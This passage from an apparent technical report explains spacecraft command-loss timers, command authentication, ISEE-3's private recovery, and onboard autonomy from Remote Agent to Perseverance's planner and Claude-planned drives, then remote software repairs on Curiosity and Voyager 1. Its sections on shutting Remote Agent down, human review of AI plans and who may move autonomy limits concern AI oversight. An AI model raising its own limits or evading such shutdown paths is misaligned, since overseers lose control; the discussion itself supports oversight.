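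An unplanned antenna breakdown is a better test of a timer's length than a planned closure. Engineers can prepare for a closure, but after a breakdown the command to lengthen the timer would have to go through the broken antenna. JPL cited the growing risk of such breakdowns as one reason for the 2020 repairs.

### A timer that nobody could change

NASA's STEREO mission launched two nearly identical spacecraft in 2006 to watch the Sun from different sides. STEREO Ahead orbits slightly faster than Earth, and STEREO Behind slightly slower. Each had a software timer that operators could adjust or disable and a hardware timer that they could not alter.

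Ossing, Wilson and colleagues, in *STEREO Superior Solar Conjunction Mission Phase*, give the length of the hardware timer as 72.332 hours. Three days suited a mission with daily contacts. It also suited the weeks after launch, when the craft were still looping around Earth and might need a manoeuvre every few days to avoid hitting it. The timer also has the advantage that no corrupted program or mistaken command can switch it off.

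The designers had hoped both craft would operate for five years. In the eighth year, the two were about to pass behind the Sun, where radio contact with Earth would be unreliable. The blackout would last about two months for Behind and three and a half for Ahead. With no commands arriving, Ahead's timer would expire every three days, 35 times in total.

Each time the timer expired, it restarted the computers and the radio, shut down the instruments, and cut power to the star tracker, the camera the craft uses to work out its orientation. Neither craft's timer had run out in almost eight years.

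The simulator on the ground could not fully reproduce this reset, so the team tested it in flight. Ahead completed its test in July 2014 with a few minor problems. On 28 September the team reset Behind by command, then deliberately sent it nothing for three days. The timer expired on schedule on 1 October. The signal dropped out and came back exactly when the engineers expected, but disappeared again a few minutes later.

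About ten days later, radio scientists extracted a few packets of telemetry from a recording of that last contact. The star tracker had been slow to determine the craft's orientation after the restart, as sometimes happened, so the software had switched on the ageing gyroscopes. One failed within seconds but kept supplying incorrect readings.

Ossing and colleagues believe that the software then tried to cancel a rotation that did not exist. It would have used the reaction wheels first, which turn the craft by spinning the other way, and then the thrusters. This would have set the craft spinning. Once the craft had turned away from the Sun, its battery would have drained within hours and its fuel would have frozen. NASA (2015) noted in a status report that the fault protection was not designed for simultaneous failures.

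The Behind spacecraft's receiver worked throughout the test, so there was no contact problem for the reset to fix. The reset, a routine for restoring contact, put the craft in a more dangerous state by turning off the star tracker. That left the craft relying on its gyroscope, whose failure caused the damage.

The team made contact again on 21 August 2016, on the 25th attempt, and found the craft rotating slowly with a weakened battery. They worked on it for 22 days without regaining control of its orientation, and last detected its signal on 23 September. Ahead had gone through all 35 resets and returned to full operation, so the design could work, but only if every restart went well.

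Ossing, Kucera and colleagues recommend in *Journey 'Round the Sun* that future missions make the hardware timer's length adjustable. If STEREO's had been, the team would have set it long enough to avoid all of Ahead's resets. Ossing and colleagues also want operators to be able to change what the reset does, so that they can remove a step chosen for the first weeks of a mission when it becomes dangerous.

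Another of their proposals, a common emergency frequency for all NASA spacecraft, would address the shared cause directly. With it, MAVEN, which was orbiting Mars, might have sent each STEREO craft the one command a day it needed while the Sun blocked the path from Earth.

An adjustable timer brings back the risk that someone sets it wrongly. Engineers could keep some of a fixed timer's protection by letting operators lengthen the timer, up to a limit set in hardware, but never disable it. The STEREO case suggests that a fixed value is the greater risk for a craft that may operate many years longer than planned.

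### Stop, return or carry on

On 21 July 2023 a series of planned commands accidentally turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, as Pasadena Now reported. The craft was 19.9 billion kilometres away, so the antenna's aim missed Earth by nearly 700 million kilometres. Ground stations could no longer receive the craft's data or reach it with ordinary commands.

Voyager 2's hardware was intact, but its dish pointed the wrong way. Voyager's command-loss routine switches to spare receiving hardware, which doesn't correct the dish's direction. Cassini's routine also reset the spacecraft's orientation, so it covered this kind of fault. Voyager 2 could instead recover through its regular program, which resets its orientation several times a year. The next reset was due on 15 October.

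If the timer was still set to six weeks and the last command had arrived around 21 July, it would have expired at the start of September. The spacecraft would then have spent about six weeks trying spare radio equipment before the scheduled turn solved the problem.

The team did not wait for either. Scientific American reported that the network had picked up the craft's carrier signal, which showed that it was still transmitting. The Canberra dish then sent what JPL's *NASA Mission Update* (2023) calls an interstellar "shout", ordering the craft to turn its antenna back toward Earth. The command took 18.5 hours to arrive, and the controllers waited 37 hours to learn whether it had worked. They regained contact on 4 August.

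Voyager 2 could have regained contact without the shout from Earth because its stored program kept running after the link failed. Many other machines behave differently when they lose contact with their operators, and for good reasons.

A train with a dead man's switch stops when the driver stops responding. This prevents the harm a moving train can do with nobody in charge, and it works because a stopped train is usually fairly safe. Some proposals for AI also make stopping the default, by giving the system a licence to run that expires unless an authority renews it. Stopping is a poor choice where people depend on the machine from minute to minute, or where the stopped state is itself dangerous.

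If a drone cut its motors in the air when it lost its radio link, it would fall on whoever was below. Many drones therefore fly back to where they took off, or land. This also keeps them from flying on out of sight until the battery is empty. But the drone needs to know of a safe place, have enough charge to get there and be able to navigate without help. If its position reading is wrong, returning may be worse than landing at once.

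The remaining option is for the machine to carry on with its last orders. This avoids losing the work and prevents a false alarm from stopping the machine. It offers no protection if the orders were wrong from the start or became wrong when circumstances changed.

For Voyager, continuing to operate without commands is the easy choice. It has nowhere to return to, and nobody is close enough for it to hurt. Stopping would save very little, because the plutonium decays regardless and equipment that is switched off gets cold. A craft that can no longer receive commands may still send useful measurements for years. If its last commands contain a mistake, the likely result is some bad data or an earlier end to the mission.

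Carrying on also requires stored orders that stay useful, and science probes differ in how long theirs do. Voyager's yearly routine and table of antenna directions can serve for years. Cassini had to correct its course so often that its stored plan would have gone out of date within weeks, so its response was to stop the science and work only on restoring contact. STEREO Ahead continued part of its science while it was behind the Sun. It turned slowly with most of its instruments off, while one that measures radio waves kept recording, interrupted every three days when the timer ran out.

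## Command authority: who may give orders and what the craft may decide

A command-loss timer registers that a command has arrived, but not whether the sender had the right to send it. Command authority is the recognised right and the technical means to give a system orders. A space agency may have the right to command a craft it owns but no longer have the money or records to operate it, while a stranger with a large enough dish may be able to command a craft that belongs to somebody else.

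Operators also have to choose how much to leave to the software on board. They can schedule every action in advance, or they can set a goal and let the software work out the rest. The more they leave to the software, the less it protects them to check who sent each command, because more of the craft's actions originate in its own computer.

### From a request to a drive

NASA's rover Perseverance has been exploring Mars since February 2021. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Maimone, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Roving on the Edge*, describe how its operators prepare a drive and how the rover carries it out. An order normally goes through these steps:

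1. Scientists or engineers request an activity, such as a visit to a particular rock.
2. Rover planners study the terrain and lay out waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. They write the route as commands.
3. They run the commands through a simulation that predicts the rover's positions and any hazards.
4. People review the result and correct it.
5. The control room sends the commands through NASA's network of large antennas.
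6. Equipment on the craft checks that the message is intact and, if the craft has this protection, that it came from the operators.
7. The rover starts the drive and keeps checking conditions. If its wheels slip beyond a set limit, for example, it stops.

NASA's *Space System Protection Standard* (2022) uses the term "command stack" for the part of this route from the first transmission at the control room to execution on the craft. It also advises missions to protect the earlier steps, when people write the commands. An intruder who can alter a command during those steps does not need a transmitter.

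Some orders, called hardware commands, skip the software checks and go straight from the receiver to a particular device, which executes them at once. Engineers can use these commands when the main computer has crashed, as the Deep Impact team tried to do in 2013. An intruder could use them too, so NASA suggests that missions treat the bit patterns of critical commands as confidential.

Verifying who sent a command does not protect against bad commands from authorized people. In 2023, Voyager 2's own team sent the commands that turned its dish away from Earth, and only simulation and review could have caught them in time.

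### Keys, counters and lock-outs

Engineers usually use a secret key to check who sent a command. The world's main space agencies agree on data formats through the Consultative Committee for Space Data Systems (CCSDS). In 2015, the committee published a standard for securing radio links to spacecraft, according to *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform*. ISO's *Space data and information transfer systems* (2016) summarises the standard as adding a security header and trailer to the ordinary data formats.

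The operators and the craft hold copies of the same key, $K$. Before sending a command $m$, the ground computes a short tag from the key, the command and a counter $n$:

$$t = \mathrm{MAC}_K(n, m).$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is a function that is easy to compute with the key and practically impossible to compute without it. The craft computes the command's tag with its own copy of the key and discards the command if the result differs from the tag it received. A random guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in $3 \times 10^{38}$ tries.

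Authentication shows that the sender had the key and that nobody altered the command on the way. Encryption separately hides the command's contents. An eavesdropper who cannot read or forge a command to fire a thruster could still record it, along with its genuine authentication tag, and retransmit it a week later, when firing the thruster would do harm.

The counter prevents this. It goes up with each message, and the craft rejects any message whose number it has already accepted. The European Space Agency (ESA) points out that operators can also use the numbers to detect unauthorised messages. If the craft's counter is ahead of the operators' own log, somebody else may have been sending commands.

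NASA requires its missions to encrypt the command stack and advises them to add authentication where they can. Its reasons include incidents on the command links of civil missions. NASA also tested its own spacecraft at the end of their missions and found that those without encryption or authentication were particularly vulnerable.

Authentication can also shut out the legitimate operators. If they lose the key, or a fault damages the copy on board, the craft will reject their commands as it would a stranger's. The counter can cause a similar problem, because receivers typically accept only numbers within a certain distance of the last one they accepted. If that distance is 100 and the operators send 150 commands during an outage, none of which arrive, the craft will reject the first command that reaches it afterward unless someone has set the ground's counter back.

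Restarts make it harder to authenticate commands. NASA recommends that a computer recover from repeated failures by discarding its stored state, but the computer still needs a key and a counter value to start with. If it falls back on an old key, the operators must have kept that key. If it keeps its current key but resets the counter to zero, it will again accept old commands that someone recorded under that key.

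NASA's standard allows a backup command link to go without encryption but still requires authentication, because missions have to balance protection against "the ability to recover from an anomalous condition". Deep-space missions may omit both encryption and authentication from the radio link if they would be a serious burden and the threat is low. The standard defines deep space as starting 2 million kilometres from Earth, about five times the distance to the Moon.

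The exemption makes sense for a craft like Voyager because a lock-out could be permanent and an intruder would need a 70-metre dish. The extra data would be a bearable nuisance, since a 128-bit tag would add eight seconds to a command at 16 bits per second. Near Earth, an intruder would need only a much smaller antenna, so the argument for leaving the link open is far weaker.

### Permission to command ISEE-3

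The law on command authority comes mainly from the Outer Space Treaty, which entered into force on 10 October 1967, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. Article VI, as reprinted in SSI's *SPS International Agreements*, makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. The appropriate state must provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities.

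Under Article VIII, also in SSI's reprint, the state that has registered a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. Going into space does not change who owns the object, so an abandoned satellite is not like a wreck that anyone may salvage. "Control" here is a legal power, which a state can have even over a craft that nobody can reach.

In 2014 a private group tried to take over a craft that NASA still owned but had stopped using. The International Sun-Earth Explorer-3 (ISEE-3) had studied the solar wind, and NASA had retired it in 1997. Its orbit was about to bring it back past Earth. Dennis Wingo, owner of the small company Skycorp, and the editor Keith Cowing raised more than $125,000 from the public to run the project, SpaceNews reported. They spent some of it flying people and parts to the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico.

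They also needed permission. NASA announced that it had never before made such an agreement for a spacecraft it no longer used or planned to use. The agreement divided the project into stages and required a new authorisation for each, after a review by a team NASA chose. NASA could withdraw its permission at any time. The agreement covered only a plan to contact the craft and move it to a point between Earth and the Sun. NASA would release the command documents under a separate confidentiality agreement and spend up to 80 hours answering factual questions, but it would provide no money.

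The two sides signed their agreement on 21 May 2014. NASA (2014) reported that eight days later the group was in two-way contact with the craft and had begun to command it. The group never got the craft into the new orbit.

NASA had power over the company, but if it had withdrawn its permission, the spacecraft would presumably have gone on accepting correct commands from anyone with the dish and the documents. The arrangement was also simple because, under the treaty, the United States was responsible for supervising the company and also had jurisdiction over the craft. According to the agreement, Skycorp had no international partners. If a foreign company had sent the commands, its own government would probably have been responsible for supervising it, while the United States kept jurisdiction over the craft.

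Many older, commercial and small satellites still use links with neither encryption nor authentication, according to *scsp URI and SCSP*, a September 2026 proposal for an internet standard. Some companies relied on keeping their protocols secret, which *Developing a CCSDS compliant platform* calls a mistake. Documents get copied and people change jobs, so the details can leak, and a protocol is much harder to replace than a key.

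Better protection on the ground only partly makes up for this. Bailey writes in *Mitigating Cyber Threats for Space Systems using Defense in Depth* that security work has traditionally concentrated on ground systems, with few or no protections on the spacecraft. Such a craft has little defence against an intruder who gets past the control room or transmits to it directly.

But ISEE-3 may also have stayed controllable because its commands required no key. NASA had destroyed some of the craft's documents under its records policy. If commands had required a key and that had been destroyed too, nobody could have commanded the craft, including NASA. A mission that uses keys has to preserve them for as long as anyone might want to command the craft, which can be decades after its funding ends.

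### How much the craft decides

A key determines who may send orders, but not how detailed those orders are. The table roughly ranks craft by how much they decide for themselves, from those that follow a timetable to those that choose what to observe.

| What people supply | What the craft decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Commands with fixed times | Very little, unless something fails | Perseverance's daily schedule before October 2023 |
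| Activities and limits on power and data | When to do each activity, and when to heat parts, wake and sleep | Perseverance's Onboard Planner |
| Waypoints and forbidden areas | The path between waypoints | Perseverance's driving software |
| Goals for a period of time | Which actions will achieve the goals | Remote Agent, 1999 |
| Permission to make extra observations | Which rock to examine | AEGIS, on Perseverance |

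AEGIS is software that searches the Perseverance rover's wide-angle pictures for interesting targets and points an instrument at them. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* explains that the rover can use it right after a long drive, before anyone on Earth has seen the new location.

The scale measures how open a decision is, but it is a poor guide to the damage a bad decision could do. AEGIS chooses its own targets, but a bad choice wastes only one observation. The Onboard Planner only reschedules activities, but it also decides when the rover sleeps. Perseverance uses more power than it generates whenever it is awake, so a planner that kept it awake too long could run down its battery.

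### Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA gave an AI system called Remote Agent temporary control of Deep Space 1, a probe built to test new technology. Until then, people had written timed sequences of commands for the craft. Remote Agent received goals and worked out the commands itself. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes its three main components: a planner that turned goals into a schedule, an executive that carried out the schedule, and a diagnostic program that compared the craft's behaviour with a model of how its parts should work.

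*Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* records that the operations team handed control to Remote Agent with a single command. Remote Agent could then turn the craft, take pictures of asteroids for navigation and run the ion engine. The project had already forbidden it to switch off the camera, because engineers worried about the effect on its temperature, and had limited it to running the engine for about 12 hours, so that the craft would stay on course for an asteroid in July.

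The experiment began on the morning of Monday 17 May. Engineers simulated a fault in the camera's switch, and Remote Agent made a new plan to work around it. At about seven on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not turned off the ion engine when it should have. Two parts of the program were each waiting for a signal from the other, so neither could continue.

Programmers call this a deadlock. It could happen only if two processes reached a certain point in the wrong order, and in thousands of runs on the ground they never had. That is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the wrong order comes up with probability $p$ each time, the chance of never seeing it in $n$ independent runs is

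$$(1-p)^n.$$

If, for illustration, $p$ is one in 2,000 and $n$ is 3,000, this is about 22 percent. The formula also assumes that the timing on the ground matched the timing in flight. If it didn't, thousands more runs on the same equipment might still have found nothing.

The craft was in no danger, and the team could stop the program. Remote Agent could exchange data with the rest of the craft only through a manager, a small program in the ordinary flight software. A single command, from the ground or from the onboard fault protection, would make the manager cut off this exchange and then shut Remote Agent down. The shutdown would work even if Remote Agent was malfunctioning, which mattered once part of it had stopped. The engineers first used simple commands to find out what had gone wrong, and then ended the run.

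By the end of Tuesday they had found the error, and they soon had a patch ready. The project refused to send it because nobody had tested it enough. Instead, it approved a new six-hour experiment with the faulty program, along with a procedure for handling the deadlock if it recurred. Keeping a known, rare fault seemed safer than adding a change that might contain an unknown one. The deadlock did not recur in the new run on Friday, and by the end the experiment had met all its formal objectives.

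People disagreed about what the experiment had achieved. Nayak and colleagues thought it had made NASA missions more willing to use highly autonomous systems. Doug Bernard, who managed the project, told McHale that NASA's leaders were not ready to hand complete control of an expensive craft to software. In *The Remote Agent Experiment*, Garret (2012) called it a technological success and a political disaster, and said that no interplanetary craft had been under fully autonomous control since.

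### A planner that stayed in charge

On 5 October 2023 Perseverance switched from preset times to its Onboard Planner, which has run the rover's schedule since then, except when the Sun blocks contact. The planner does less than Remote Agent did. According to JPL's slides on the software, people still list the activities and set the minimum and maximum battery charge.

The planner's main job is to recover time and power that human planners used to waste. The rover has to warm its motors and instruments before using them. People on Earth can't know exactly how cold a part will be, so they allowed extra time for heating, which left the rover awake and idle. The planner can read the actual temperature and start heating later. It reschedules when the rover wakes and when an activity fails or finishes early or late.

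*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that by late September 2025 the planner had run 10,688 scheduling cycles in 656 Martian days, or about 16 a day. No fault had forced the team to go back to the old method. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (October 2026) puts the gain in scientific productivity at more than 10 percent.

The designers gave up some performance to make the software easier to predict and test. Once the planner has scheduled an activity, it does not go back and try other arrangements, and operators know the order in which it will consider activities. The designers showed that every calculation must end. They also tried a method for adjusting how far ahead the planner commits to activities, but dropped it because the gain did not justify the extra code. Development began in 2016, and the rover got the scheduler seven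 years later.

### A route planned by a language model

The Mars rover Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December along routes planned by Claude, Anthropic's language model, which ran on Earth. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving. Claude analysed pictures taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a path, critiqued and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.

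The commands then went through the usual checks. Engineers ran them on a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables. The human drivers also reviewed the routes and made small changes. Pictures taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, gave them a clearer view of a narrow corridor between sand ripples, and they split the route there into shorter segments.

JPL's announcement says that the AI created the route without input from human route planners. By Anthropic's account, this is true of the draft but not quite true of the route the rover received. The correction also shows why the human check was useful, since the drivers had information that the model lacked. Two successful drives are too few to show much about how often a route like this would fail without the drivers' check.

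The engineers expect to halve their planning time this way, and they may need to because their team has shrunk. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people, more than half the rover's robotics team, left between September 2024 and December 2025, and that the team could replace only 40 percent of them because of budget cuts. A smaller team that plans faster could send the rover on more drives, but it would have fewer people to review each one. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, 2026) reports that NASA was still testing an AI tool for preparing routes in August 2026.

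### Who moves the limits

People approved Claude's plan before the rover moved, but the Onboard Planner and the driving software act on plans that nobody has reviewed. A signal to Mars can take about 20 minutes, so people could hardly approve 16 new schedules a day or every turn around a rock. They can instead set limits beforehand and study the results afterwards. Those limits provide much of the control that review provides for a plan made on Earth.

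Changing a limit is therefore a different kind of decision from making or carrying out a plan. When Perseverance landed, its driving software ruled out any slope steeper than 16 degrees. Engineers had based this limit on a test rover's worst results in pure sand on Earth. The limit worked for three years on the crater floor. Then, from 20 March to 24 May 2024, the rover could not drive autonomously at all because the ground was too steep or too rocky.

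A rover that could raise its own limit might have saved those two months. It would have had three years of safe driving as evidence, but nearly all of that driving was on gentler ground, so it was a poor guide to steep slopes. Before the engineers raised the limit, they ran large numbers of simulated drives to make sure the change would not harm the rover's driving in general. People also watched closely when higher limits went into use. On one hill that had looked easy, the wheels slipped so much that many drives stopped early.

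People sometimes suspend a protection altogether, as they do for critical events in flight. The rover measures its own movement by comparing successive pictures, and normally stops if this fails too often. In late 2024 it reached ground so featureless that the method kept failing. For the drive on 3 December, the planners switched off the usual stop and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover's design allows it to free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it.

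Software can also weaken a limit without changing it. The planners mark areas that the rover must not enter, and the rover avoids them using its own estimate of its position. If that estimate is 30 metres off, the boundaries the rover follows are also 30 metres off. For most of the mission, people on Earth corrected the estimate. On 2 February 2026, after a drive of 159 metres, the rover corrected it without help for the first time by matching its pictures to a map made from orbit.

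The calculation ran on a commercial processor with at least 46 unreliable bits in its memory, so engineers had the rover repeat it and use the answer only if two results agreed, normally to within 10 centimetres. The first attempt that day failed because of a memory error. The next two gave identical positions, so the rover adopted that position.

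## Changing the software of a craft no one can reach

Engineers write flight software, the programs that run on a spacecraft's computers, for working hardware and the mission they expect, but hardware can fail and the mission can change. NASA's Curiosity rover landed on Mars in August 2012 with software for the flight and landing. On its fifth Martian day, engineers replaced this with software for working on the surface, which they have kept changing since.

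In *Building a lifeboat*, Byrne, Quade and colleagues (2022) count software updates among the hardest and most dangerous things the Curiosity team does. If an update stops an office computer from starting, someone can reinstall the old program by hand. On Mars, every repair has to arrive by radio and may have to pass through the software the update broke.

### How engineers replace a program from a distance

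Missions differ in the details, but a careful update goes roughly like this:

1. Engineers write the change, and a review board decides whether to allow it, much as people approve a rover's commands before a drive.
2. They run the new code on a simulator or on a duplicate of the craft's computer, together with the rest of the software, because a change can break something it was never meant to touch.
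3. They send the code in pieces to memory that the craft is not using. The old program keeps running in the meantime, so if a piece gets lost they can simply send it again.
4. The craft transmits what it has stored, and engineers compare this with what they sent.
5. They order the computer to start from the new copy, at a time when the craft has nothing urgent to do and an antenna is listening.
6. They watch the telemetry for some days before they rely on the new functions.
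7. If the new program fails, the computer goes back to the older copy, which engineers keep in memory that the update cannot write to.

On a slow downlink, the craft can save time in the fourth step by sending only a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file. A 32-bit checksum misses random damage about once in four billion cases. Either method can show only that the code arrived intact, so engineers still need the simulation beforehand and the days of watching afterwards to catch mistakes in the code itself.

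The craft must be able to return to the old copy without an order from Earth, because the new program may be unable to receive one. It can make the switch, for instance, as one stage in a series of failed restarts, or when its command-loss timer runs out.

An old copy of the software also becomes less safe with time. Voyager's engineers have rewritten its fault protection so that it will not turn on heaters the craft can no longer power. If a craft like that fell back on a copy from before such a change, it would avoid the bad update but might overload its power supply. Engineers therefore have to update the fallback copy too, preferably not on the same day as the main one.

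### Code that has to keep working

Engineers should make the fewest changes to the code that receives and carries out commands and the code that starts the computer. A mistake in a camera's program means losing some pictures until engineers send a correction. A mistake in the program that packages telemetry is worse, because engineers can't see the state of the craft while they fix it, but they can still send the correction. If the command code fails, the craft can't accept a correction, and if the startup code fails, the computer never runs the command code.

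As long as both parts work, engineers may be able to repair almost any other mistake in the software. Few improvements to either part would be worth the risk of losing that ability.

Holloway, Denison and colleagues record in *Six Years and 184 Tickets* that the mission of NASA's Viking 1 Mars lander ended when a patch accidentally and permanently overwrote software the lander needed to communicate with Earth. The patch itself may have been sound, since the damage came from what it replaced. Engineers could not send another patch to repair the damage because the first had broken the communication link. Checking where the patch would write might have prevented the loss, as might a protected copy of the communication software that the lander could have restored by restarting.

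Holloway and colleagues, who worked on Curiosity's software at JPL, bring up Viking 1 to explain an advantage of the rover's most common kind of update, the hot patch. The Curiosity team has three ways to change the software:

| Method | What it changes | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hot patch | The copy of the program in working memory | Until the computer next restarts |
| Cold patch | The same, but the computer then saves the altered program to permanent memory | Until another update replaces it |
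| Full update | The entire program in permanent memory | Until another update replaces it |

A hot patch disappears at every restart, so the rover has to reinstall it each time. By October 2022 Curiosity had received only 13 hot patches but had installed them more than 57,000 times. When the rover goes into safe mode, it starts up without them. If a hot patch caused the trouble, this removes it without anyone on Earth having to identify it first.

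The drawback is that the rover also loses the good patches in safe mode. Any correction it needs to survive there has to be a cold patch or part of a full update.

### Curiosity's update of April 2023

Engineers can write, test and send a hot patch quickly, so they come to rely on them, and the patches pile up. Each is a separate file, and keeping the version on the ground the same as the version on Mars gets harder with each one. Patches can also interfere with one another. If each of 13 patches can be either on or off, the software has

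$$2^{13} = 8{,}192$$

possible configurations. Engineers test only the combinations that the rover is likely to use. Holloway and colleagues add that the team had no uniform process for making and managing patches, which left "multiple places where mission-ending mistakes were possible".

In April 2016 the software team proposed a full update, called R13, that would absorb the existing patches and make later ones safer to install. It offered the project two packages, one with seven changes for $462,000 and one with 18 for $659,000, or about $66,000 and $37,000 a change. The larger package would cost less per change because engineers must retest a whole section of the software after altering any of it, and the retest costs the same for one change as for five.

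This makes it more efficient to save changes up, and people keep finding more worth adding. The project chose the larger package and then asked for further ideas. Engineers sorted more than a hundred proposals into four categories, hoping that the board in charge of changes would turn some of them down, but it rejected only one. The final list had 56 corrections and 53 new features. Twenty-seven developers, most of them on loan from other projects, worked on these for three and a half years, and testing took another two and a quarter years. The project approved R13 for use on Mars in September 2022.

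Meanwhile the team had to repair a computer it would need as a backup if an update went wrong. Curiosity carries two main computers so that one can replace the other, as NASA JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* explains. In 2019 a chip in one computer's permanent memory developed a fault, and the rover had to switch to the other. Byrne and colleagues describe R-Hope, the rescue program that engineers wrote for the damaged computer. The fault prevented the engineers from using many of the usual safeguards, presumably because the computer had no safe place to keep an old copy of its software. They sent 49 files over six weeks, by several routes, and got the computer working again as a backup. The whole job took 19 months, which both papers describe as remarkably fast.

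The R13 update reached the Curiosity rover as 51 files. TechSpot's *Curiosity Mars rover gets its latest interplanetary software patch* reports that engineers installed it in steps they could reverse and kept the previous version in backup memory. The team paused the rover's science work from 3 to 7 April 2023 to install the update. With the new software, Curiosity processes pictures faster and pauses for a moment between stretches of a drive instead of a full minute. It also steers less, which reduces wear on its damaged wheels.

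Jonathan Denison, who led the Curiosity rover's engineering operations team, said that "hitting the install button was a little scary" (NASA JPL, *NASA’s Curiosity Mars Rover Gets a Major Software Upgrade*, 2023). Even after more than two years of tests, he thought nobody could know exactly what would happen until the software was on Mars.

### One spacecraft as the test for another

The Voyager team had no comparable way to test a patch that it finished six months later. The patch was for the computer that keeps the dish pointed at Earth, which had sent garbled data from Voyager 1 in 2022. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Voyager Team Focuses on Software Patch, Thrusters* (2023) explains that the computer had been writing commands into its memory instead of carrying them out, and that one of the missed commands led to the garbled data. Engineers found that the computer had entered the wrong mode, but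 not why. They could not rule out a repeat on either craft, which the patch was meant to prevent.

The team worried that the patch might overwrite essential code, the kind of accident that ended Viking 1's mission. A mistake in the pointing computer could also turn the dish away from Earth and weaken both radio links. They spent months writing and checking the patch, then decided to risk it on Voyager 2 first, because Voyager 1's greater distance makes its data more valuable.

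The team planned to upload the patch on 20 October 2023 and read back the pointing computer's memory to check that the code was in the right place. If no problems appeared, they would wait until 28 October to send a command testing the patch.

The team also changed Voyager 2 first when it patched the error routine in 2005 and swapped heaters in 2026. The two craft were identical at launch, which makes each a better test for the other than most simulators would be. But they have aged differently. Voyager 1 has lost half the memory of its data computer, while Voyager 2 has lost only a block of 256 words, so a patch for that computer could fit on Voyager 2 but not on Voyager 1.

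In September and October 2023 the engineers also changed how both craft use their thrusters, this time by command instead of a patch. Each firing leaves a little residue in tubes 25 times narrower than the main fuel lines, and after four decades some of the tubes were clogging. The engineers now let each craft turn almost one degree farther before its thrusters correct it, so the thrusters fire less often. Some data may be lost when the dish is slightly off target, but the team expected the change to keep the tubes open for at least five more years.

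### The repair of Voyager 1

On 14 November 2023, Voyager 1 stopped sending readable data. Its radio signal remained steady but carried a repeating pattern of ones and zeros. The craft was still carrying out commands. Engineers came to suspect the flight data subsystem, the computer that packages scientific and engineering data for the radio, but they would normally have used that data to examine it.

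On 1 March 2024, engineers sent Voyager 1 a command they called a "poke". NASA describes it as a gentle prompt for the computer to try different sequences in its program, in case these bypassed a damaged section. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* reports that the command reset the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction to run.

The answer arrived on 3 March, after a round trip of 45 hours. One part of the data stream now looked different from the rest, but it was not in Voyager's normal format and the team did not know what it meant. An engineer with the Deep Space Network, NASA's antenna system, decoded it. By 10 March the team knew it was a copy of the computer's entire memory, including its program.

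They compared this copy of the memory with one Voyager 1 had sent before the fault. NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* reports that about 3 percent of the memory was corrupt. The damage suggested that a single chip had failed. An energetic particle might have hit it, or it might have worn out after 46 years.

The chip was tiny even by the standards of the time. It held 256 bits, one from each of 256 words of memory. A word here is a group of 16 bits that the computer handles together. An instruction with one wrong bit may be a different instruction, so the computer could no longer trust any of the 256 words. The whole memory has 8,192, which gives

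$$\frac{256}{8192} \approx 3.1 \text{ percent.}$$

Nobody could replace the chip, and the computer's backup memory had failed in 1981, so the engineers had to move the lost code to another part of the same memory. No free space was large enough to hold it whole. They divided it into sections and stored them wherever they fit, with instructions to jump from the end of one section to the start of the next.

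The engineers also had to correct every reference to the moved code elsewhere in the program. Suppose a routine moves from address 1000 to address 3000. Any instruction that sends the computer to 1000 must now send it to 3000. If the engineers overlook one, the computer will run whatever is left at the old address.

They did this by hand and could not test the result. Jeff Mellstrom, a chief engineer at JPL, told EEJournal that the program's language had documentation, but that no development tools, hardware testbed or emulator remained. To save time, the team chose not to build a processor simulation, and Mellstrom wrote that the code was verified "by inspection only".

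That carried limited risk because the data computer was already sending nothing usable, and a different computer decodes Voyager's commands. If the new code had failed, the engineers could probably have sent another version. An untested patch to the command computer would have been much riskier.

Voyager 1's engineers began with the code that packages engineering data, which would let them see the craft's condition while they repaired the rest. They sent it on 18 April, and NASA reported that on 20 April they could check the craft's health for the first time in five months. They moved the remaining sections over the following weeks, and the craft was back to normal science operations by June.

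### The data fault of November 2026

Voyager 1's data stopped again on 14 November 2026, three years to the day after the earlier outage. The antenna in Canberra picked up the carrier signal with no data encoded on it, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). By 18 November, engineers were also checking whether the outage was connected to the 48-hour silence in October.

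Project manager Suzanne Dodd told Foust that the fault was "not something unseen before", compared it to the one in 2023 and expected data again before too long. NASA announced no progress in its update of 27 November, quoted in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (Tangermann, 2026). The team was still diagnosing the fault, and NASA recalled that repairing the 2023 fault had taken until June 2024.

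Similar symptoms can have different causes. If another memory chip has failed, the engineers know a method that works, but they have less free memory for it. If the fault is in the unit that puts the data onto the radio signal, moving code around in the computer will not help. As in 2023, they have to identify the cause without the data they would normally use.

### People and records

In the 2024 repair, the radio did its part quickly. The poke and the first patch each needed a round trip of 45 hours, which comes to less than four days out of more than five months. The failed chip had made 4,096 bits of memory unusable, and at Voyager's uplink rate engineers can send that many in

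$$\frac{256 \times 16 \text{ bits}}{16 \text{ bits per second}} = 256 \text{ seconds,}$$

a little over four minutes, not counting the extra bits that identify and check a command. Most of the five months went on diagnosis and on rewriting the code. For that the engineers needed documentation of a programming language from the 1970s and an old copy of the memory. Without these, a working uplink would have let them send the craft a new program, but they would hardly have known what to write.

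The team had already lost much of what it once used for such work. Matsumoto describes a testbed that JPL used during the planetary flybys. It broke down often, and fewer and fewer people could repair it. It did not survive the project's move to a new location in the early 1990s.

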